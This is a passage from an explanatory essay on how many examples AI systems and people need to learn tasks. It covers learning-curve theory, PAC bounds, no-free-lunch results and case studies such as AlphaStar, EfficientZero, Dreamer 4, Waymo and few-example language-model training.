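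Still, the theorem partly supports the long-tail argument and partly weakens it. General skill would not reveal a fact like the office's ban on sorting one column, so a learner has to learn something separately for each such case. But in Feldman's model, one example can be enough for a whole subpopulation if the learner retains it and applies it to similar cases. Premise 3 assumes far more examples per task. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples may also be useful in combination.

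### What counts as one task

All of these figures depend on how finely work is divided into tasks. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a language model and a human reviewer each listed the tasks in 200 job descriptions, and the model found an average of 12 per description to the reviewer's 8. Splitting tasks makes any tail longer, and with fine enough splitting every piece of work is unique. If each of the million tasks in the example becomes ten equally common variants, 90 percent coverage takes 2.37 million tasks instead of 237,000, even though the work is the same.

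Grouping has the opposite effect. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) broke O*NET's compound tasks into simple activities, each with a verb and an object, and arranged similar ones into families. The 20,950 tasks yielded only 15,989 activities, because many occupations share them. One activity, "select method", is part of a task that involves choosing how to stain chromosomes to tell them apart. Someone who is good at selecting methods in general may not know which stain to use.

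A more useful rule is to count two pieces of work as the same task if a system that has learned one can do the other to standard without further examples. The number of tasks then depends on the learner. Paying suppliers at a thousand offices might be one task for an experienced bookkeeper who gets an hour's explanation at each, assuming the explanation doesn't count as examples. The same work might be a thousand tasks for a model that has to practise each office's rules. Feldman similarly argues that subpopulations depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data and need not match any human category.

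Premise 2 still holds in this form, but it is no longer independent of premise 4. Splitting tasks raises $N$, the number of rare tasks in the cost formula, but if the resulting tasks are closely related, it should also raise $t$, the share of examples that earlier training saves. A million rare tasks are a serious obstacle if each is new to the learner, but a much smaller one if the learner recognises most of them as variants of something it can already do.

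## What sample efficiency measures

Sample efficiency describes how many examples a learner with a given prior needs to reach a target level of performance on a task. The prior is whatever the learner brings to the task before its first example. Premise 3 of the long-tail argument, that AI systems need far more examples per task than people, has no definite meaning until someone specifies the learner, the prior, the target, and the task.

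The number of examples needed to learn a task depends on the learner, the task, the required accuracy and what the learner already knows. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 invoices to learn to pay an office's suppliers. Another learner with the same background might need only 200 because it forgets less. The first learner might need 10,000 examples for tax returns. Getting nine payments in ten right is much easier than getting 999 in 1,000 right. A bookkeeper with twenty years' experience will need fewer invoices than a school-leaver, but that is almost no evidence of which of them learns faster.

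### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how a learner's error on new cases changes as it gets more examples. According to Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a power law with an offset often fits measured curves well:

$$\text{error}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. The constant $c$ is the error that remains however many examples the learner gets, for instance because some invoices are ambiguous. The constant $a$ is the avoidable error after one example, and $b$ sets how quickly that error shrinks. Halving the avoidable error takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many examples, which is four times as many if $b$ is 0.5 and 1,024 times if $b$ is 0.1. In most of the theoretical work reviewed in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), $b$ is 0.5 or 1, but measured values for deep networks are often lower.

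Rearranging the formula gives the number of examples that a target error $\varepsilon$ requires:

$$n = \left(\frac{a}{\varepsilon - c}\right)^{1/b}$$

A simple learner with $c = 0.04$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$ needs 25 examples to reach an error of 10 percent, while a flexible one with $c = 0$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ needs about 316. To reach 3 percent, the flexible learner needs about 6,400 examples, and the simple one never reaches it because its error stays above 4 percent. Which learner is more sample-efficient therefore depends on the target error. Real learning curves also cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of two standard methods on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with the simpler method ahead on small samples and the more complex one ahead on large samples.

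The formula summarises measurements and is not a law. In another of the reviewed studies, an exponential curve fitted best on 64 datasets and a power law on only 13. Some learners get worse with more data.

Even a good learner can have a slowly falling learning curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, models a learner that masters any situation after meeting it once and never forgets it. If all situations are equally common, the learner's error falls exponentially. If they follow a long tail, in which frequency falls as $1/\text{rank}^s$ with $s$ above 1, the error falls as a power law with exponent $b = (s-1)/s$. For $s = 1.2$, $b$ is one sixth, so halving the error takes 64 times as many examples. The model leaves out transfer between situations, so a learner that generalises could do much better. Still, when the task itself has a long tail, a huge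 training set is weak evidence of slow learning.

### How the prior changes the count

A theorem shows how much the number of examples a learner needs depends on its prior. A hypothesis is a candidate rule for doing the task, and $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses that the learner considers possible. The theorem assumes that one of them is correct. The learner gets $n$ random examples with the right answers and picks any hypothesis that agrees with all of them. *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes (Schapire and Mittal, 2013), proves the following result about how large $n$ must be for the chosen rule to have an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

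1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is above $\varepsilon$. It gets a random example right with probability below $1 - \varepsilon$.
2. The examples are independent, so a bad hypothesis gets all $n$ right with probability below $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
3. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
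4. Require this to be no more than $\delta$, take logarithms, and solve for $n$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that whether an invoice needs a second signature depends on ten yes-or-no facts about it. These facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and a rule can give either answer for each combination, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. If we round the exponent to 1,000, the learner needs about 69,600 examples for an error of at most 1 percent ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) with 95 percent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$). If it knows enough about offices to narrow the list to $2^{20}$ sensible rules, or about a million, it needs about 1,700. The task, the target and the way of learning from examples are the same in both cases, so the prior alone cuts the number of examples by a factor of 41.

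Each halving of the list reduces the number of examples needed by only about 69, because that number depends on the logarithm of the list's size. Making the target ten times as strict multiplies the total number needed by ten.

These numbers are worst-case guarantees and can be far too high. If all 1,024 combinations are equally common, a learner that memorises the answer for each will get its average error down to 1 percent after about 4,700 examples. But the theorem assumes that one of the rules is perfect. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives a version without this assumption, which guarantees only that each rule's error on the examples is within $\varepsilon$ of its error on new cases. This version replaces $\varepsilon$ with $2\varepsilon^2$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$, which raises the two requirements to about 3.5 million and 88,000 examples.

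The theorem also assumes that examples arrive at random. Suppose that invoices above some limit need a second signature, and that 1,000 limits are possible. By the original formula, about 990 random invoices are enough. An employee who can ask the manager about any amount can halve the remaining range with each question and find the limit in ten. So comparing a person who asks questions with a model that is given a training set partly measures how each gets its examples.

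### No free lunch

Learning is impossible without a useful prior. If a coin toss decided the right answer for each of the 1,024 combinations, a learner who had seen 1,023 of the answers would still have only an even chance of guessing the last.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Wolpert proved that every learner gets exactly 50 percent of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved that every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly but another learner will do perfectly. A learner that is efficient on some tasks must therefore be inefficient on others, and its efficiency always depends on how well its prior matches the world.

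In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, proposed a prior that gives some weight to every pattern a computer could generate. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a simple argument to show that no actual program can learn all of these patterns. For any program that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, there is a sequence in which every digit is one to which the program gave a probability of no more than 50 percent. A computer can generate this sequence by a definite rule, but the program will never learn to predict it. Sterkenburg adds that universal learners can exist if the definition of success is weak enough.

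Goldblum and colleagues argue that these limits matter much less for real data. Real data compresses well, whereas nearly all possible datasets are noise that no much shorter program could reproduce. In one experiment, they turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, even though the tables had no spatial structure. This suggests that a general preference for simple rules can help with very different tasks.

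Such a preference does not have to exclude any hypothesis. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a flexible set of hypotheses with a "soft preference for simpler solutions". In the formula, $\ln(1/P(h))$ then replaces $\ln|H|$, where $P(h)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $h$. Learning a rule with a prior probability of one in a million takes as many examples as picking one from a list of a million, even if the full set of hypotheses is infinite.

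This could let one learner handle most human tasks with few examples, but it helps less with arbitrary local facts, because a rule against sorting a spreadsheet's fourth column is no simpler than a rule against sorting its fifth.

### Four common confusions

Sample efficiency can be measured by the total data a learner has received since it began learning, or by the marginal data it needs for the next task. A language model may have read trillions of words in total and then need three samples to adopt a new invoice format. Likewise, an employee's two decades of life count toward the total, and the first week at work is marginal. The total matters to someone building a system from scratch with limited data. For the long tail of tasks, the marginal amount matters more, because a developer pays for pretraining once but may have to pay for more examples with every rare task.

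**Real and replayed experience.** Viering and Loog trace learning curves to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted how many repetitions it took to memorise nonsense syllables. Each repetition used the same material, so it added no new examples. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess from about 44 million games against itself and no games between people. One could call that 44 million examples or zero, depending on whether simulated practice counts. If an office has had only a dozen cases of its March currency problem, a model can go over each one a hundred times, which gives it 1,200 rounds of practice from 12 real examples. Replay may help the model learn more from those cases, but it adds no new facts about the supplier.

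**Samples and computation.** The theorem covers the number of examples a learner needs, not the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. A computer can check a million rules one by one but could never check $2^{1000}$, so a learner could need very few examples and still need an impossible amount of computation. Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as separate from efficiency in information. A developer with few invoices and plenty of computers would reasonably choose a different learner from a developer with many invoices and few computers.

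Suppose a model can already follow eight common invoicing conventions and only needs to find out which one an office uses. If any two conventions give different answers on half of all invoices, eight random examples will identify the right one with more than 95 percent confidence. The examples show the model which convention to use, although an observer could think they taught it invoicing. The difference may not matter to an employer, but this kind of success is poor evidence of how the model would do on a task for which it doesn't already have a suitable ability.

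### Chollet's formal measure

The formal version of Chollet's definition of intelligence uses the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, written $K$. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task to the target level. Each of the following is a quantity of information relative to the length of $S$:

- **Priors**, $P$, are the part of the solution that the system contains at the start. If $K(S \mid \text{system})$ is the length of the shortest program that can produce $S$ with the initial system as input, then $P = \left[K(S) - K(S \mid \text{system})\right]/K(S)$.
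- **Experience**, $E$, is the relevant information in the training that is new to the system.
- **Generalisation difficulty**, $G$, is the part of $S$ that is still missing when one has both the initial system and the simplest program that did best in training.

Leaving aside averages and weights, each task contributes

$$\text{skill} \times \frac{G}{P + E}$$

Chollet averages this over the possible courses of training and over the tasks in question, with more weight on tasks that people value.

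As a simplified example, suppose two systems end up equally good at paying suppliers, and the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The well-prepared system starts with 900 of those bits, gets 50 from training, and works out the last 50. The novice starts with 200, gets 300 from training, and works out 500. If $P$, $E$ and $G$ are these amounts as shares of the 1,000 bits, the fraction is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, for the well-prepared system and 0.5/0.5, or 1, for the novice. A system that can do the whole task before training has nothing left to work out, so it scores about zero however good its work is.

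Chollet also adjusts experience for repetition. A hundred steps of training count as only ten for a fast learner that absorbs everything useful in the first ten, because the other ninety are repetitive, but they count as a hundred for a slow learner that needs them all.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The score also discounts knowledge from earlier training, which an employer would pay for. A model could therefore score badly on Chollet's measure and still be a counterexample to the long-tail argument if its prior covered most rare tasks. Efficient learning in Chollet's sense matters most for tasks that the prior does not cover.

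### Tasks nobody has done before

One objection to the term "sample efficiency" is that it is misleading, because its meaning is unclear when there are no samples. People often do things that nobody has done before, such as starting a new kind of business, and no one can supply examples of these in advance.

The objection does show that counting examples cannot fully explain competence. A person may succeed at a new task by reasoning from existing knowledge, without learning anything along the way. Comparing sample efficiency is then meaningless, and better learning may not fix an AI system's failure at the same task.

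But people can have experience to learn from even when they have no examples of the finished achievement. The founder of a new business tries a price, loses customers, changes the product and tries again, and we can ask how much an AI system would learn from the same attempts. We can also make this comparison for ordinary learning on the job, which premise 3 is mostly about. The comparison will often be rough, because learning and reasoning are hard to separate. A new employee who is told once about the landlord's invoices and works out why they are an exception is doing both.

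## How many examples different tasks take, and why the number varies

AI systems have learned tasks from as little as one mathematics problem and as much as thousands of years of simulated play. The table keeps each figure in its original unit because hours of recorded play, miles of driving and worked solutions can't be converted into one another. It also lists what each system started with, which can affect the figure as much as the task does.

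| Task | Starting point | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing StarCraft II | Random weights | 971,000 human games, then about 13,300 years of self-play | Ranked above 99.8% of human players |
| Playing 26 Atari games | Random weights for each game | About 2 hours of play per game | Above the human score in 15 games |
| Finding a diamond in Minecraft | Random weights | 2,541 hours of recorded human play | Success in 0.7% of hour-long attempts |
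| Driving a taxi | Earlier generations of the system | Over 270 million driverless miles, plus billions in simulation | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but trouble with roadworks |
| Turning objects in a robot hand | Random weights | Nearly 100 million interactions | Handles many object shapes |
| Fetching hidden objects with a robot | A general AI model and a library of skills | A limited number of attempts at each missing skill | Success in 50–80% of tasks |
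| Contest mathematics, by imitation | Pretrained model | 817 worked solutions | From 16.5% to 57.1% on a hard contest |
| Mathematics, by reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | 1 problem, attempted about 2 million times | From 36.0% to 73.6% on a standard test |

### Games

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player builds up an army while seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate human players. It learned from 971,000 of their games, or 18.5 years of play at about ten minutes a game, which placed it above 84 percent of ranked players. Twelve agents then played one another and their own past versions for 44 days, which took the main agents above 99.8 percent. Going from 84 to 99.8 percent took about 700 times as much play as reaching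 84 percent.

The figure of 13,300 years is an estimate from the training set-up. Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second but used every step twice, so only about 25,000 were new. A step covered 0.369 seconds of play on average. Over 44 days this gives

$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 1,100 years per agent. For an earlier AlphaStar that trained for 14 days, bit-tech quotes DeepMind's own figure of up to 200 years per agent. At that pace, 44 days would give about 630 years, so the estimate is probably right to within a factor of two or so.

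Atari games are far simpler. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, gave their system 100,000 moves in each game. The system learns a model of the game, plans its moves inside that model, and goes back over old experience as its play improves. Much of its practice is therefore imagined and does not count towards the two hours. A few of its results show how uneven it is:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
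|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

Its average score was 2.4 times the human score, with random play counted as zero, and the developers describe its play as superhuman on that basis. But Breakout, Asterix and Demon Attack account for about half of that average. The system beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, one more than the original EfficientZero did in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021).

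Freeway is the most instructive failure. The player steers a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. EfficientZero V2 never scored in two hours of play. The original EfficientZero and several other methods scored above 20 in the same amount of play, so two hours is evidently enough for some methods to learn the game.

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes longer still. A player must gather wood, make a series of better tools, and dig, which takes an experienced person about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system trained entirely on recordings of people playing. It learned to predict the next frame of video after each action, and then practised inside its own predictions. In 1,000 one-hour trials in the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent,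 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. An older system trained on 270,000 hours of online video rarely got past making sticks.

Dreamer 4 was the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game, but it succeeded in only seven of every thousand attempts, too few to count as doing the task to standard. Its predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), could practise in the game and found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play if a step lasts a twentieth of a second.

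### Driving and robots

The driving figure measures how much experience Waymo has, which may be far more than the task requires. Waymo's own safety analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. Most of these miles probably added very little, because one quiet stretch of road is much like another. If police held back traffic at a closed road once every million miles, 270 million miles would contain only 270 such cases, spread over many cities and kinds of closure.

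The number of examples needed also depends on the size of the network. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that larger models performed better and needed less data. A driving network has to run on the car's own computer, which limits how much a developer can enlarge it to reduce the driving data it needs.

Robots that learn by trial and error have needed a great deal of practice. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite a controller that took nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of varied shapes using a camera. *CHASE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can also draw on a general-purpose AI model. When asked for a mug, the robot may infer that the mug is in a drawer but have no skill for opening drawers. The model then makes a limited number of attempts, and the system checks which of them physically worked. It trains a small controller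 on the successful attempts and keeps the new skill only if the skill passes tests in new arrangements.

The robot completed 50 to 80 percent of the tasks in which it had to find an object and also lacked a skill it needed. The small number of attempts it took per skill is not comparable with the 100 million, because the general model already contained much of the information about what a drawer is and how it opens.

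### How fast error falls

Some of the variation comes from the exponent $b$ of the learning curve, which sets how quickly error shrinks as examples accumulate. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger portions of several datasets. The exponents they measured in 2017 mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, with word prediction near the bottom of the range and image recognition near the top. Halving the error takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much data:

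$$2^{1/0.35} \approx 7 \qquad\qquad 2^{1/0.07} \approx 20{,}000$$

Two tasks could therefore look equally hard at first and be thousands of times apart by the time a developer has halved the error.

One possible reason comes from the model in *Learning Curve Theory* (Marcus Hutter, 2021), in which a learner masters each situation after meeting it once. The exponent is 0.35 if the frequency of situations falls as $1/\text{rank}^{1.54}$, and 0.07 if it falls as $1/\text{rank}^{1.08}$. In this model, a moderately heavier tail of rare cases within a task is therefore enough to produce the whole range. Real networks also generalise between situations, so this is at best part of the explanation.

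Noise can make an exponent look lower than it is. The simple learner from before has an avoidable error of $0.3\,n^{-0.5}$ and an unavoidable error of 4 percent, so its total error falls from 7 percent at 100 examples to 4.3 percent at 10,000. Someone who ignored the unavoidable error would calculate an exponent of about 0.1 instead of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the learner was slow.

### How much an attempt reveals

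A learner that practises by trial and error gets only a score, and the score may say very little. If an attempt passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, the most a pass-or-fail score can carry, and 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1 percent.

Picking one rule out of a million takes about 20 bits of information. A learner that passes half the time therefore needs at least 20 attempts, one that passes 1 percent of the time needs at least 250 or so, and one that passes once in a thousand needs at least 1,750 or so. Practical methods usually need far more. As the learner improves, it needs fewer attempts to get the same amount of information from a task, until it passes nearly every time and the score again provides almost none.

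When AlphaStar's developers chose opponents for struggling agents, they weighted each candidate by $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the agent's chance of winning. That weight is largest at 50 percent, where the result of a game is most informative. Even then, the result of a ten-minute game provides at most one bit of information, and 13,300 years of play is about 700 million such games.

Demonstrations can carry much more information. If a model assigns a probability of one half to each token of a 1,000-token solution, the solution contains 1,000 bits that the model did not have. Many of those bits concern wording rather than the task, so 1,000 is a generous upper limit on what the solution can teach the model about the task. The amount of information in demonstrations still helps explain why human games were so important in training AlphaStar. In a simplified version of the experiment, Vinyals and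 colleagues found that an agent trained without human games was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

A developer can also give the model more information per attempt by scoring several things separately. A rubric with ten independent yes-or-no items could provide up to ten bits per attempt. For the office that pays its suppliers, separate marks for the amount, the currency and the signatures would give a model far more information than one verdict on the month's accounts.

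### How late the feedback comes

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, proposed a measure of delay in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). A task's effective horizon length is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The total experience needed for training is then

$$\text{experience} = \text{number of comparisons} \times \text{effective horizon length}$$

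If training takes 100,000 comparisons, a one-second horizon requires 28 hours of experience, a one-hour horizon requires 11 years, and a one-month horizon requires more than 8,000 years.

The horizon can be much longer than a single attempt, because success is partly luck. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model that succeed with probability of about $p$ and differ by $d$. Each measured success rate has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$ after $n$ attempts, so the difference has twice that. For the true difference to be two standard deviations, each version needs

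$$n \approx \frac{8\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

attempts. At $p = 0.5$, spotting a ten-point improvement takes 200 attempts per version, and spotting a one-point improvement takes 20,000. With ten-minute games, the second comparison would need 139 days of play for each version. Reinforcement learning does not test changes one by one like this, but it faces the same noise.

Some of the evidence fits Cotra's account well. AlphaStar's main reward came at the end of each game, and its training took thousands of years of play. EfficientZero V2 failed badly at Private Eye, a detective game in which a player must search a lot between rewards.

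Dreamer 4 fits less well. It learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings at 20 frames a second, and predicting the next frame gave it feedback on every one of about 180 million frames. One piece of feedback per hour would have given only about 2,500, which seems far too few for a network with 2 billion parameters. The recordings also mark when players completed any of 20 intermediate tasks, and another part of the network learned to estimate future rewards from the current position. Most of what Dreamer 4 learned therefore had a horizon of a fraction of a second, although the falling success rates along the chain of tools suggest that longer tasks are still harder.

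*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates the length of a problem from its structure, using puzzles in which a model must combine numbers to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, models could solve 68 to 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 percent of six-number ones at least once in 32 tries. Among four-number puzzles, the smallest model was right 88 percent of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61 percent of the time when it divided a single number by an expression made from the other three. In the second case, the model has to choose division before it has worked out the divisor.

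They conclude that structure, not length, determines difficulty. This is slightly overstated, because success fell on the longer puzzles. But the models gained some ability at longer puzzles without practicing on them, which simply multiplying by task length would not predict.

The effective horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to how many examples a task takes when a system learns from scratch and gets a single score at the end. It overstates the number when earlier training covers most of the task, or when someone can score the intermediate steps. A long horizon remains a serious problem when nothing along the way predicts the outcome. For example, an office that wants to know whether paying suppliers early will win it better terms next year gets only one answer per supplier per year.

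### Distance from earlier training

Dreamer 4 also tests how much earlier learning reduces the number of examples needed later. Hafner and colleagues gave the model all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' key and button presses for only a small part of it. With 100 hours of recorded actions, the model predicted the effects of actions 85 to 100 percent as well as a version that had them all, depending on the measure. With 10 hours, it did 53 to 75 percent as well. It had learned most of how the game works from video alone, and it needed relatively few examples with recorded actions to connect that knowledge to the controls.

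They then withheld all recorded actions from two regions of the game that look nothing like the main one. The system still did 76 to 80 percent as well there as with full records if it had watched video of those regions. Without the video, its predictions were poor. The 100-hour figure therefore applies to a system that has already watched thousands of hours of Minecraft, not to learning the game's controls in general.

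Language models offer more extreme cases. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 817 worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. They argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and needed only a few demonstrations of how to use it in extended reasoning.

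To test this, they trained an older model of the same size and design on the same 817 solutions. Its pretraining included less high-quality material on mathematics and code, and it reached only 10.0 percent. The two models may differ in other ways too, but this is strong evidence that most of the ability did not come from the 817 solutions.

The full number of examples involved is also larger than 817. Ye and colleagues selected their problems from tens of millions, using other AI models to remove the easy ones. Many of the solutions came from models that had been trained with extensive reinforcement learning, so the small set passed on the results of a vast number of earlier attempts.

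The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training the same model on 100,000 solutions from a less selective collection left its contest score at 6.5 percent, lower than before the training. In another comparison, training on 500 problems with the best-explained solutions produced a score about 15 points higher than training on the same problems with the worst-explained solutions.

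### Teaching or revealing

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single problem. In several experiments, it was a question about wind pressure on a sail, whose last step is to find the cube root of 2,048. The official answer was 12.8. Before any training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 12.7, which is closer to the true value, in 58 percent of attempts, so it clearly did not need to learn how to solve this problem.

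Training on one problem raised a model's score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics questions, from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems did no better. But the model made 1,024 attempts at each training step, or about 2 million over 2,000 steps, so the training set is tiny only if we count problems rather than attempts.

They also varied the reward while keeping the sail problem. Here are the best scores from those runs:

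| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for the official answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for a wrong answer the model sometimes gives, 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for an absurd answer, 929725 | 64.4% |
| No reward for any answer, only encouragement to vary the output | 63.4% |

The model practically never answers 929725, so it learned nothing from the score in that run. It still improved by 28 points, compared with 39 when trained with the official answer, so only about 10 points seem to depend on having a sensible target answer. The untrained model sometimes produced repetitive text and never stated a final answer, and Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to fixing its format.

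Results from other models support the same reading. A sister model already tuned to follow instructions scored 73.4 percent before practising the sail problem and 74.6 percent after. One example therefore raised the untuned model to roughly the tuned model's starting score. A general-purpose model with less mathematical training started at 3.2 percent and reached 43.6 percent with one problem but 57.2 percent with 1,209. The additional problems helped more when a model had less of the ability to start with.

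These tiny training sets thus mostly bring out abilities the model learned in pretraining, so the gains from them are weak evidence about tasks that pretraining did not cover.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model something new, beyond revealing abilities it already has. Park and colleagues trained a model on puzzles that excluded one pattern of calculation, dividing two numbers and adding a third, and every longer pattern built on it. Before training, the model could write such expressions but almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as training used. After practice on other patterns, it began to solve those puzzles, because it had learned when to combine steps it could already do.

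### Is there a typical number of examples per task?

No single figure for "examples per task" is defensible. After two hours of play, one system reached 13 times the human score in Breakout but scored zero in Freeway. With the same 817 solutions, one model reached 57 percent and another 10 percent. A figure is meaningful only if it is reported with the learner, its prior, the target, the kind of feedback and the quality of the examples. Even then, it may be a poor guide to the next task.

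This changes how to read $n$, the number of examples each rare task needs in the cost formula of the long-tail argument. A single value can represent the whole tail only if it is the average, and a few tasks that need far more examples than the rest can dominate an average. Suppose that 90 percent of rare tasks need 10 examples each, 9 percent need 1,000, and 1 percent need a million. The average is about 10,100, which makes the whole tail look infeasible to cover, but a developer could cover 99 percent of these tasks with less than 1 percent of the examples the whole tail needs.

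Premise 3, that each task takes an AI system many examples, is therefore not true of every task. It holds for tasks that are very different from anything in earlier training, and for those that give late, noisy or uninformative feedback. It supports the long-tail argument only to the extent that rare tasks are of these kinds, and a rare task need not be. An AI system may need only one sentence of explanation to handle an unusual invoice, while learning to drive in traffic, a common task, has taken hundreds of millions of miles.

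## Whether people really learn from far fewer examples than AI

Premise 3 of the long-tail argument compares AI systems with people, so it also depends on how much experience people need. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Patel argued that people need far less than AI systems do. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls close to a million times more. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A person can also learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work on their own.

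The estimate of 200 million words is, if anything, too high. At 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, a person would encounter 210 million words in 18 years. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, which would total 36 to 126 million by age 18. The million-fold ratio applies only near the top of Patel's range for models, because it requires 200 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million.

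The driving comparison is weaker. Patel says even if we count a teenager's 16 years of life as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 270 million driverless miles would take about 11 million hours, or roughly 115 times as long. The 10 billion miles Tesla's customers have driven with its software would take about 4,300 times as long. Neither figure is the minimum a system needs to learn to drive.

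These ratios also compare learners that end up with different abilities. A leading model has learned far more facts than any one person, and Knoche notes that in 2022 language models were already better than people at predicting text. Nobody has measured how many tokens a model would need to become only as capable as a typical adult.

### What people know before they start

Knoche regards the teenager's 20 hours as a short course of fine-tuning after almost two decades of pretraining.

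An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), which Knoche describes, shows how much this earlier learning can matter. They removed cues that people normally rely on from a simple platform game. In one version, plain blocks replaced recognisable objects such as ladders and monsters. In others, background textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on, things with the same function looked different, or the whole game was turned on its side. Most of these changes slowed players considerably. When the researchers masked the main object-related cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Many players said they had resorted to memorising sequences of moves.

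The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller version of the game. Hiding the meaning of objects barely affected it, because it started with no prior knowledge of what objects are for, such as that ladders are for climbing. But it learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike.

So in this game, knowledge of everyday objects cut the time people needed by at least a factor of ten. The experiment doesn't show how people would do without any prior knowledge, since the players could still see shapes, find their way around and expect objects to persist. A commenter on Knoche's post cites more direct evidence that priors matter. A system with built-in general human assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. Another commenter objected that this was not a deep-learning system, so the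 result shows that the assumptions help but not that deep networks could acquire them easily.

### What evolution could have supplied

Some human priors may be inherited. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. Each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs can take one of four forms, so it can store about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte per pair.) The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which is 25,000 for every bit in the genome, so genes cannot specify the strength of each connection.

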